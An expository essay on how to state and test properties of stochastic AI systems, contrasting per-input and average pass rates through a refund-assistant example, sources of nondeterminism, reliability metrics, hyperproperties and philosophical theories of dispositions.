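# When a stochastic AI system has a property: holding consistently versus holding on average

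## Why the same AI system can pass a test once and fail it the next time

A stochastic AI system can respond differently each time it receives the same request. Most systems built on large language models are stochastic because these models generate text piece by piece from probabilities. Developers often connect a model to tools such as a database or a payment system, which makes it an agent, a system that acts as well as writes. People still describe these systems in unqualified statements, such as "it follows the refund policy" or "it does not leak customer data". One test is usually enough to show how a conventional program handles a request, but not how a stochastic system does. These statements are therefore incomplete until someone adds which requests they hold for and how often.

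An online shop might use an AI assistant to handle refunds. The shop allows refunds within thirty days and tells the assistant to pass later requests to a member of staff. A customer asks for a refund on a jacket bought four months ago. When the operator sends this same request ten times, each in a new conversation, the assistant passes it to staff nine times and issues the refund once.

A support manager might say that the system more or less follows the policy. An auditor might say that it doesn't, because a rule about payments should bind every time. They agree about what happened in the ten attempts but disagree about what "follows the policy" means. The shop is invented, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a very similar case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which an airline's agent approves the same refund query in three attempts out of five and denies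 it in the other two. They point out that treating two customers in the same circumstances differently exposes the airline to legal and reputational trouble.

### Inputs, runs and pass rates

An *input* is everything the system receives at the start: the customer's message, the order record, the policy document, and the available tools. A *run* is one execution of the system on one input, so the operator made ten runs on a single input. The *criterion* is the test for whether a single run passes or fails.

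The pass rate depends on the criterion. One possible criterion is "the ineligible customer got no money." *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a stricter one for a refund agent, a list of eight rules. Among other things, the agent must verify who the customer is before acting on the order, confirm eligibility before moving any money, and tell the customer only what its observations support. Suppose the assistant skipped the identity check in two of the nine good runs. It passed nine of the ten runs by the first criterion but only seven by the stricter one.

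The *pass rate* of an input x, written p(x), is the probability that a run on x meets the criterion. Nine passes in ten runs give only an estimate of p(x). A system with a true pass rate of 0.8 would pass exactly nine of ten runs about 27% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.98 would do so about 17% of the time.

Pass rates also differ from input to input, sometimes widely. In *Bank-World* (2026), each model attempted a set of banking tasks eight times. Grok passed the Market Street task six times and the Brenneman task zero times, while Sol passed Market Street zero times and Brenneman all eight times. A single pass rate for either model would not let a bank predict how that model would do on both tasks.

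The last term is the *input distribution*, which is how often each input occurs in a test set or in actual use. Suppose the assistant handles ordinary requests correctly in every run and late returns correctly in 90% of runs. If late returns make up half of the test set, the average pass rate is 0.95. If they make up one in a hundred requests at the real shop, it is 0.999. Both figures are correct because each is an average over a different mix of requests.

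### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source is deliberate. At each step a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. Suppose that at T = 1 the assistant's next token is "escalate" with probability 0.9 and "approve" with probability 0.1, odds of 9 to 1. Halving T to 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, so "approve" falls to about 1.2%. Doubling T to 2 takes the square root of the original odds, 3 to 1, so "approve" rises to 25%. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, a single unlikely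 draw can lead the rest of the run towards a payment.

As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability, so the randomness should disappear. In practice, some variation remains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Computers round numbers after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and the chips that run language models add up long lists of numbers in an order that can change. This usually doesn't affect the output. But if a recipe could continue with "eggs" at 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the texts diverge from that word on.

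The order changes largely because of other people's traffic. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that nearly all language-model services are non-deterministic primarily because their load, and with it the batch size, varies.

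Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on the probabilities themselves, with 50 repetitions of each configuration on four types of chip. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01% across the repetitions, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. Almost all the large changes were in tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. The softmax formula explains this: at T = 1, a small change δ in a token's score shifts its probability by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 and only 0.01δ at p = 0.99. A clear-cut refund case would therefore come out the same nearly every time, while a borderline one could vary. The tests used fairly small models, each on a single chip, and the researchers note that spreading a model over several chips may add more variation.

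A change in wording does not always change the verdict. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports how often success or failure itself changed. A baseline agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice, with the same prompts and at temperature zero. It succeeded on 88 tasks the first time and 91 the second. The totals differ by only three, but fifteen outcomes changed, because the agent failed six tasks it had previously completed and completed nine it had previously failed. Two runs are too few for a general estimate of the variance, as the paper notes, but they show that a nearly steady average can hide many changes in individual outcomes.

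Agents add further sources of variation, since a run includes whatever the tools return. A page may load late, or a search may return different results. In many tests the "customer" is also a language model, whose replies are randomly sampled too. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) made purely cosmetic changes to the computer environment in which agents performed desktop tasks. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three of its runs fell from 61% to 56%. They found no significant change for the other two models in that experiment.

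Sometimes the grading varies too. Testers often use another language model as the grader, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that such judges reverse their own verdicts when the grading is repeated. Setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate of one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, from 13.9% to 7.9%, but its verdict on one question still flipped half the time. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), whose AI grader agreed with itself in 93% to 97% of cases when rerun at temperature zero, concludes that readers should assume every rate includes some of this noise. If an operator sees one failure in ten, the error may therefore be the grader's rather than the system's.

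The system may change over weeks and months. Joshi and colleagues note that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it. OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and it provides an identifier, the system fingerprint, to help them track such changes.

Because training involves randomness, repeating the same training recipe yields a somewhat different model. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) describes an experiment by Qian and colleagues, who repeated identical training procedures with identical data and found that measures of fairness still varied by up to 12.6% between the resulting models. This variation is between separately trained models, not between runs of one finished model. It matters when a developer retrains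 a model and keeps quoting the old test results. Whether a person is rejected may also depend on which of several equally good models a company happened to deploy.

### Variation that probability can describe, and variation that it may not

Cooper and her colleagues also draw a distinction that matters for every claim stated as a rate. A process is *non-deterministic* if the same inputs can produce different outputs. It is *stochastic* if, in addition, probability theory can describe its outcomes, which is not true of every non-deterministic process.

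Sampling a token is a straightforward stochastic process because the software computes the probabilities before the draw. But no one has specified a distribution for server load. The number of requests other users send in the same second varies with the time of day, and the provider may also change its hardware.

The claim that the assistant follows the policy in 98% of runs assumes that the pass rate is stable. An auditor who runs every test on a quiet Sunday night estimates the pass rate under light load, which may or may not match the rate on a busy Monday. More Sunday runs would only make the Sunday estimate more precise. The auditor can either limit the claim to stated conditions (model version, provider, settings, dates) or spread the runs over the conditions that customers will meet. Either way, readers need to know the test conditions to interpret the percentage.

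The distinction is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Cooper and colleagues were writing about training and treat a finished model as deterministic, which suits the credit-scoring models in their examples but not a language model that samples its words. The distinction also depends on what counts as the input. Joshi and colleagues observe that if the whole batch counts, the server may well compute a fixed function, while each user still sees answers change. The definition of input above excludes other users' requests, so their influence shows up as variation between runs. Fu and colleagues measured this sort of variation by treating the shifts in probability as a random variable, and found shifts of similar size across models and chips, but there is no guarantee that future shifts will resemble past ones.

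### Why a fixed seed or a temperature of zero is no repair

Engineers can make a system's random draws repeatable by fixing the *seed*, the number from which the software's random generator starts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a seed for each request that makes outputs repeatable even above temperature zero, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Engineers can also remove the rounding differences. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions. With software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 were identical.

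An operator can make the refund assistant repeatable by fixing the seed, but this replaces one system with another without correcting anything. Suppose p(x) is 0.9 for the late return and all of the variation comes from the random draws. Once the seed is fixed, the same draws recur in every run, so p(x) becomes either 1 or 0. About nine seeds in ten give an assistant that always escalates this request, and the rest give one that always pays. Averaged over all possible seeds, the pass rate is still 0.9. If a customer words the request slightly differently, the same seed may lead to the other result.

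Lowering the temperature changes the probability of each answer, so it can raise or lower the pass rate. If a model answers a true/false question with a single token, setting the temperature to zero makes a correct answer with a probability of 0.6 certain and one with a probability of 0.4 impossible. In an example by Miller that *GYROval* cites, this raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 without any further training.

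Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero and using batch-independent arithmetic lowered average success for one agent and raised it for two others. Average success fell from 0.329 to 0.293 for the agent using Qwen-3VL-8B, but rose from 0.226 to 0.259 with OpenCUA and from 0.253 to 0.290 with UI-TARS-1.5. Results still varied between runs under these settings. The Qwen agent completed 29% of tasks in an average run but only 17% in all three runs.

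A system can also be repeatable and wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models five times on each of sixty graduate economics problems, at a nominal temperature of zero. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models gave varying answers. Someone who checked only whether the answers agreed would have preferred the models without a reasoning mode.

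Some recent models don't let the tester choose the temperature. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. A tester who sets the temperature to zero on such a model is measuring the system at its default setting, perhaps without knowing it.

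Thinking Machines Lab regards non-determinism as a bug to fix, while Joshi and colleagues object that a single repeatable answer hides rare and dangerous ones. Much of this dispute depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer trying to replay the run in which the assistant paid for the jacket has good reason to fix the seed, but an auditor trying to estimate how often customers will encounter that failure has to test the system with the settings customers get.

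That system has a pass rate p(x) for each input x, and each input occurs with some frequency. The claim "it follows the refund policy" contains no numbers. It could mean that p(x) is 1 for every input, that p(x) never falls below some minimum, or only that the average is high. Which facts about p(x) make a claim like this true?

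## What "the system has this property" can mean

A claim such as "the assistant follows the refund policy" has at least six readings. They differ in which inputs the claim covers and how often a run on those inputs must meet the criterion. The table lists them from strongest to weakest. The *domain* is the set of inputs the claim covers, such as all refund requests in English. The Greek letters stand for failure rates the speaker will accept, such as 0.01.

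| Reading | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal claim | Every possible run on every input in the domain passes | no possible run on any x fails |
| Probability one | On every input, the probability of a failing run is zero | p(x) = 1 for every x |
| Per-input threshold | Every input has a pass rate of at least a stated value | p(x) ≥ 1 − ε for every x |
| Threshold on most inputs | Inputs that make up most of the use reach the stated value | Pr[p(x) ≥ 1 − ε] ≥ 1 − δ |
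| Average pass rate | The mean pass rate over the input distribution reaches a stated value | E[p(x)] ≥ 1 − η |
| At least one run somewhere | Some run on some input can pass | p(x) > 0 for some x |

Pr and E are the probability and the mean when someone draws x from the input distribution.

The weakest reading is of little use for a policy, but it is the usual sense of "can". "The assistant can leak customer data" is true if one possible run on one input leaks. This exactly negates the claim that the assistant never leaks, so a single leaked record refutes that claim, but not the claim that the assistant keeps data private in 99.9% of runs.

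### Which readings imply which

Each reading implies the ones below it, as long as the numbers in them are compatible. The universal claim and the probability-one claim can differ in truth only when a run can go on for ever. Suppose the assistant calls a payment system until a call succeeds, and each call fails independently with probability 0.1. The probability that the first n calls all fail is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the assistant eventually succeeds with probability one. An endless series of failures is still possible, so the universal claim is false. If the operator allows only five attempts, the probability that they all fail is 0.00001, so both claims are false.

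The universal claim is hard to satisfy for generated text. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, because exp(z/T) is positive for any score z. If the software samples from the whole vocabulary, every text up to the length limit is a possible output, including texts that break the policy. Rounding can turn the smallest probabilities into exact zeros, and many developers set the software to ignore unlikely tokens, but neither step specifically targets policy violations. A developer who wants a universal claim about payments can enforce the rule outside the model, for example by making the payment system reject refunds after thirty days regardless of what the model writes.

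The lower steps follow by simple arithmetic. If the assistant has a pass rate of at least 0.99 on every input, it also has one on most inputs, whatever the mix. If it reaches 0.99 only on inputs that make up 95% of its use, its average pass rate is still at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, even if it always fails on the remaining 5%. In general, the average is at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε). Any average above zero requires at least one run that can pass.

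A per-input threshold is equivalent to requiring the average to meet the same threshold for every possible mix of inputs. If every pass rate is at least 0.98, so is any average of them. Conversely, a mix can consist of one input repeated, so if the average is at least 0.98 for every mix, each input's own pass rate must be too. Someone who promises only an average therefore relies on the mix staying as it was. The refund assistant's average depended on the share of late returns, although its pass rate on each request never changed.

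If the average is exactly 1, every input that occurs with any frequency must have a pass rate of 1. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfectly accurate agents would also be reliable, so reliability would not need to be measured separately, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. Two agents with the same average below 1 can behave very differently.

### From an average back to individual inputs

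An average does limit how many inputs can have a high failure rate. Let f(x) = 1 − p(x) be the failure rate of input x, and suppose the average failure rate is 1%. Let s be the share of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, that fail at least 10% of the time. These inputs contribute at least 0.1 × s to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So 0.1 × s is at most 0.01, and s is at most 10%.

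If the average failure rate is η, the share of inputs with a failure rate of t or more is at most η/t (Markov's inequality). For example, with an average failure rate of 1%, at most 2% of inputs can fail half the time or more, and at most 1% can fail every time.

No one can tighten the bound without knowing more about the system, because some systems reach it, such as the refund assistant with few late returns. That assistant's average failure rate is 0.1%, so at most 1% of its requests can fail 10% of the time or more. Late returns fail 10% of the time and make up exactly 1% of requests.

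The bound weights inputs by how often they occur, so it can obscure how many different inputs have trouble. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 kinds of request. Ten common kinds make up 90% of the traffic and never fail. The other 990 make up the remaining 10% and fail one time in ten. The average failure rate is 1%, even though 99% of the kinds of request fail 10% of the time.

If the average failure rate is η, the same reasoning shows that an input with frequency q fails at most η/q of the time. With 100 equally frequent inputs and an average failure rate of 1%, this bound is 1, so one input could fail every time. To guarantee that each input passes at least 90% of the time, the operator would need an average failure rate of 0.1% or less. An average is therefore a weak basis for claims about rare inputs. For an input that occurs once in a million requests, the same guarantee would require an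 average failure rate of at most one in ten million.

### Two systems with the same average

Two systems each receive the same 100 equally frequent inputs. System A passes on each input 95% of the time. System B always passes on 95 of the inputs and always fails on the other five.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 95% | 95% |
| Pass rate of the worst input | 95% | 0% |
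| Chance that ten runs on a random input all pass | about 60% | 95% |
| Chance that at least one of the ten passes | almost 100% | 95% |

If the runs are independent, ten runs of system A all pass with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. System B's outcome depends only on the input. With probability 0.95, the input is one of the 95 good ones and all ten runs pass.

These two systems are the extremes among all systems with an average of 95%. The chance that ten runs on a random input all pass is the mean of p(x)¹⁰. This mean can't exceed 0.95, because p¹⁰ is never larger than p. It can't fall below 0.95¹⁰, because the mean of a tenth power is at least the tenth power of the mean (a case of Jensen's inequality). So a system that averages 95% can have anywhere from about a 60% to a 95% chance of passing ten runs in a row. For this reason, some testers also publish pass^k, the chance that all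 k runs pass.

Whether system A or system B is more consistent depends on what "consistent" means. System A passes at least 95% of the time on every input but doesn't reach 99% on any. System B passes at least 99% of the time on 95 of its 100 inputs and never passes on the other five. A is more consistent across inputs, while B is more consistent across runs on the 95 inputs it passes.

The two systems also need different repairs. Rabanser and colleagues observe that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allow targeted debugging and safe deployment with suitable guardrails. An operator who finds system B's five bad inputs can send them to staff, and the system then handles the rest correctly. This doesn't work for system A, whose failures can occur anywhere. But if the operator runs A three times and takes the majority answer, the failure rate drops from 5% to about 0.7%, again assuming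 independent runs with only two possible answers. Majority voting leaves system B at 5%. Voting also helps only if it happens before the system acts, because it can't undo a refund that one of the runs has already paid.

Running each input once would hardly distinguish the systems, because both would fail about five inputs. If each input were run a second time, system B would fail the same five, while system A would mostly fail different ones. On average, system A would fail only 0.25 inputs both times.

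Statisticians express this difference by splitting the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the total variance into data variance, which comes from differences between questions, and prediction variance, which comes from differences between runs on the same question. For a single pass-or-fail result with an average of 0.95, the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for both systems. A's is all prediction variance, because every input has the same pass rate, while B's is all data variance, because each input gets the same verdict on every run.

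*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) proposes reporting the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, called the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). System A has an ICC of 0 and system B has an ICC of 1. The paper tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require reasoning and tools. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with an ICC of 0.629. About 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results on these questions therefore came from differences between runs on the same question.

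Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that an accuracy gain from replacing a component of an agent is trustworthy only if the ICC also improves. This rule seems too strict. Suppose a developer replaces system B with one that passes each input 99% of the time. The average rises from 95% to 99% and the worst input from 0% to 99%, but the ICC falls from 1 to 0. The ICC measures how concentrated failures are on particular inputs, not how rare they are. Mustahsan and colleagues themselves note that a low ICC may mean only that the tasks differ little in difficulty.

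### Repeatability is not success

Repeatability means that repeated runs on an input give the same verdict. Holding consistently also requires that verdict to be a pass. A system that fails every run, like the refund assistant with a fixed seed that happens to produce a failure, is perfectly repeatable.

Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability with a score called outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, with p estimated from repeated runs. Two independent runs agree, by both passing or both failing, with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². The score is therefore the chance of agreement, rescaled so that a coin flip scores 0 and complete agreement scores 1. System A scores 0.81, and system B scores 1, as does a system that always fails.

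The measure is meant to be independent of how capable the agent is, so an improvement can lower the score. If an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.

The same property complicates one of their findings, that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. But a small model could also get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time. Readers also need the pass rates to tell these explanations apart.

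A property can hold consistently even when the output varies. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming tools, for which varied output is an advantage. If the criterion is "offers three workable ideas", a tool can offer different ideas in every run and still have a pass rate of 1.

### Properties that no single run can show

All six readings start from a verdict on a single run. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, describes an error that can be identified from the record of one run. A booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June, but the agent still books the 14th. Khan notes that how often such errors occur is a property of the distribution over runs. In tests with GPT-4o, the error rate was 1%, 35%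 and 100% on three kinds of work, and Khan had designed the first and last of these to produce extreme results.

Some properties, such as even-handed treatment of political opponents, don't apply to a single run. If a user asks a model for a persuasive essay in favor of one party's healthcare policy, neither a refusal nor a helpful answer shows whether the model is biased, because that depends on whether it refuses the same request for the other party equally often. Even-handedness depends on how the model's behavior toward one side compares with its behavior toward the other, so it is a distribution-level property.

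Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built around such comparisons. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the prompts in each pair make requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives. A grading model compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If a model defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in bullet points, it gets a low score. The grader also checks for refusals and for whether the model acknowledges opposing views.

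This method tests pairs, each of which can pass or fail, so the question of averages and thresholds applies to pairs just as it did to single inputs. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, scored 95% for even-handedness in Anthropic's evaluation, which used nine pairs per topic and weighted all pairs equally. If each pair simply passes or fails, 95% could mean that the model gives occasional lopsided answers on every topic, as system A would. It could also mean that the model is lopsided in every pair on seven or eight topics and fair on all the others, as system B would be.

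The result also depends on the input distribution. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by how much the public currently cares about them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* instead describes a test that uses a representative set of user prompts to reflect how people use ChatGPT. A model that is lopsided only on rarely discussed topics would do better on such a test than on one that weights every topic equally.

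One pair of transcripts isn't enough either if the model is stochastic. Suppose a model refuses requests from each side 10% of the time, independently. Its refusal rates are even-handed, yet it refuses exactly one of the two requests in 18% of pairs. A model that instead refuses side A 5% of the time and side B 15% of the time does so in 18.5% of pairs. The first model refuses only A in 9% of pairs and only B in another 9%, while the second refuses only A in 4.25% and only B in 14.25%. A tester who counts one-sided refusals without recording which side was refused would barely notice the bias.

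A model can also have equal overall refusal rates for left-wing and right-wing requests while treating the two sides unequally on individual topics. For example, it might refuse only the left-wing requests on one topic and only the right-wing requests on another. So anyone who claims equal treatment also has to state whether the rates match on each topic or only on average.

A single transcript can show some kinds of political bias, such as giving unsolicited political opinions, which Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid. "Politically unbiased" therefore combines requirements on single runs with requirements on many runs together, and an auditor has to test the two differently. Cooper and colleagues make the related complaint that legal writing on machine learning concentrates on individual decisions and summary error rates. They recommend also looking at the distribution of possible outcomes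 for each person.

### Hyperproperties

Computer scientists had a theory of such properties before today's language models. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *trace* as the sequence of states that a system goes through in one run. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's traces are in the set. One of the paper's examples is "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". Each run either obeys or breaks this rule, and a single run that breaks it shows that the system doesn't satisfy the property. Requiring every run to obey the rule is the universal reading in the table.

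A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted systems, where each system is a set of traces. Deciding whether a system satisfies it requires considering the traces together. Clarkson and Schneider use response times to show how this differs from a trace property. "The mean response time in each run is less than one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is less than one second" is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. A system with a few very slow runs can violate the first and satisfy the second.

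By this definition, a claim about a pass rate is also a hyperproperty, since no single run can satisfy or violate "at least 98% of runs pass". Unlike with even-handedness, though, each run still passes or fails on its own. Repeatability is also a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a security rule called observational determinism, under which runs that start out looking the same to an ordinary user must continue to look the same. It takes two runs to violate this rule.

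Security researchers need hyperproperties mainly for secrecy. If "does not leak" means that the customer's card number never appears in a reply, a single run can violate the rule. Under a stricter rule, *noninterference*, actions by users with access to secrets must not affect what other users observe. Checking a run against this rule requires knowing whether the other users could have seen the same thing without those actions. An assistant could break the stricter rule without printing a secret, for example by replying more cautiously whenever a customer's file contains a fraud warning.

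Clarkson and Schneider also show that restricting a system's behavior can make it violate a hyperproperty. They describe a system that holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit. It can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the hyperproperty that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. If the system is restricted so that it always outputs the secret bit, it violates this hyperproperty, even though every remaining run was possible before. This can't happen with a trace property, because if every run was acceptable before the restriction, every remaining run still is.

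The same thing can happen when an engineer fixes the seed of a language model. If every possible run obeyed the refund policy before, every run still does. But a model that refused each political side 10% of the time may now always refuse one side's request and always answer the other's. An auditor who has established equal treatment under random sampling would have to test for it again.

The secret-bit example also shows why a list of possible outputs may not be enough. If the original system picks its three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret two times in three, so an observer who sees a 1 has good reason to guess that the secret is 1, even though both outputs were always possible. A useful secrecy rule for a stochastic system has to compare how likely the outputs are, not only which ones can occur.

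### Probability thresholds in model checking

In probabilistic model checking, engineers verify a randomized system by describing it as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. They write claims about probability as formulas, often in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), and software calculates whether the chain satisfies them.

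In *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Katoen describes a logic whose main operator sets a threshold on the probability of the paths that meet some condition. Each path corresponds to one possible run of the system. The formula P≥0.98(escalate) means that, from the current state, the assistant escalates the request with a probability of at least 0.98. This formula is either true or false, so a system whose runs vary can still definitely have a property such as "escalates at least 98% of the time".

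Katoen describes the operator as the probabilistic counterpart of "for all paths" and "for some path" in non-probabilistic logic. Most of the table translates directly. "For all paths" expresses the universal claim, P≥1 expresses probability one, and P>0 expresses "at least one run". A per-input threshold means that P≥0.98(pass) holds in every starting state, with one starting state for each input.

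To express an average, one adds an earlier state from which the chain draws an input from the input distribution, and requires P≥0.98(pass) in that state. The formula is the same as for the per-input threshold, but it applies before the input is chosen. PCTL can also express the threshold on most inputs, by nesting one threshold inside another. In the earlier state, P≥0.95(next P≥0.99(pass)) means that the chain has a probability of at least 0.95 of moving to an input whose pass rate is at least 0.99.

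Equal treatment is harder to express because the P operator compares a probability with a fixed number, while equal refusal rates require comparing two probabilities. An auditor could keep the rates within two percentage points of each other by requiring both to lie between 9% and 11%, but a model that refused both sides 30% of the time would fail this test despite treating them equally. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar limit in standard non-probabilistic logics, which can refer to only one path at a time and so can't express many hyperproperties. It proposes two new logics, HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, that can refer to several paths at once.

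For language models, PCTL is more useful as a precise notation than as a method of proof. A model checker has to work through the states of the chain, and a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different replies of 100 tokens each. In practice, testers estimate p(x) by running the system repeatedly.

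## How often a thing must behave a certain way to have a disposition

A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks, because fragility consists in how the glass would behave under certain conditions. Philosophers call such a property a *disposition*. Solubility and a short temper are also dispositions, and "follows the refund policy" seems to be one too, since it can be true of the assistant on a day when nobody asks for a refund. Much of the debate is about how a disposition relates to behavior, such as whether a fragile glass has to break every time someone drops it, usually, or only sometimes.

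### Why "it would break if someone dropped it" is not enough

The *simple conditional analysis* is the simplest way to explain a disposition by what a thing would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) states that, on this analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break if someone dropped it. The standard theory explains "would" using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. The glass would break if it breaks in all of the worlds that contain the drop and otherwise differ least from ours. Because it must break in all of these worlds, the statement that it would break is either true or false, with nothing in between.

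The best-known counterexamples involve outside interference. The encyclopedia describes a fragile glass whose packing material *masks* its fragility, so the glass would survive a blow. It also describes a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but *mimics* fragility, because a man who hates styrofoam would tear it apart if he heard it being struck.

A filter can also mask an AI model's disposition. If a model tends to reveal card numbers but a filter deletes them, the two together don't leak. The model still has the tendency, which will show if the operator removes the filter. Anyone who claims that "it doesn't leak" therefore has to say whether "it" includes the filter.

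Some philosophers respond to such cases by making the condition more specific, such as a drop from one meter, through ordinary air, onto a surface of a stated hardness. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that conditional analyses fail even if they deal with interference. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses their main example, a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one weak corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. If the specific condition describes that drop, the conditional is true of the block, but no one would call the block fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass that survives one precise kind of drop and breaks in all the others is fragile, even though the conditional for that one drop is false of it.

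The simple analysis also has trouble explaining how one glass can be more fragile than another, because one true conditional can't be more true than another. In *Natural kinds and dispositions*, van Rooij and Schulz (2021) consider a possible repair, on which one liquid is more flammable than another if it burns in more of the worlds close to ours. But the simple analysis requires a flammable liquid to burn in all of the closest worlds. A liquid that burns in fewer of them than another fails to burn in some, so the analysis implies that it isn't flammable at all.

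A single conditional also has trouble covering the variety of conditions in which a disposition can show itself. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, points out that a glass may break when a soprano sings to it and an old chair may split when its owner moves it to a room with a different temperature. "It would break if someone hit it with a hammer" leaves out both cases. The broader "It would break if stressed" includes them, but it can be false of a fragile vase, which might survive the stress of a move to a warmer room. "It would escalate if someone asked for a late refund" has the same weakness, since it covers many different requests and the assistant may handle some better than others.

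### A suitable proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman propose instead, in the version that Vetter quotes, that a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases. A *C-case* is one specific way for the condition to come about, such as a drop from a certain height, at a certain angle, onto a certain floor. The concrete block would break in very few of these cases and the crystal glass in nearly all, so only the glass is fragile. This makes comparisons simple, because the more fragile of two things is the one that would break in a greater proportion of cases.

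According to van Rooij and Schulz, the first version of the proposal required the behavior in "most" cases. Manley and Wasserman replaced this with "a suitable proportion" because an illness can be disposed to spread on contact even if most contacts don't spread it.

A C-case is much like an input, since it fixes the situation but not necessarily the outcome. Under the proposal, a system can therefore follow a policy even if it fails on some inputs. Within each case, however, "would" is still all-or-nothing, which is a problem when chance is involved.

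### Two thresholds

Vetter imagines an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every dropping case. Since it could survive any given drop, there is no case in which it breaks in all of the closest worlds. The proportion of cases in which it *would* break is therefore zero, so the proposal implies that it isn't fragile. Ordinary plates may be like this too. Vetter cites the philosopher John Hawthorne's argument that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, any dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways. She says the plate is surely fragile, whatever this implies about the word "would".

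Language models normally have the small chance of failure that would be exotic in a plate. If an assistant has a pass rate of 0.99 on every request, its average pass rate is 0.99, but the share of inputs with p(x) = 1 is zero, so there is no request that it *would* handle correctly in this strict sense.

Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter distinguishes two things this could mean. Either the object has a high chance of breaking in every world where the case occurs, or it actually breaks in many of those worlds. Both interpretations require two thresholds, one for the share of cases and one for the chance (or frequency) of breaking within a case, and Vetter notes that these need not be equal. They correspond to the two numbers in the "threshold on most inputs" reading, the required share of inputs and the required pass rate on each of those inputs.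 The claim "the assistant follows the policy" doesn't specify either number.

Vetter prefers a single threshold. She suggests describing each case so completely that it has only one outcome. A case is then a whole possible world, including its entire history, centered on a particular object at a particular time. If a plate may or may not break, it breaks in some complete cases and not in others. The plate is disposed to break if it breaks in a suitable proportion of these cases.

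Her main argument is that one proportion is simpler than two and works as well, so anyone who wants two has to show what the second one adds. She also objects that a theory about high chances makes the breaking itself irrelevant, because it seems to describe a disposition to *have a high chance* of breaking instead of a disposition to break. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, not to have refuted the two-threshold theory.

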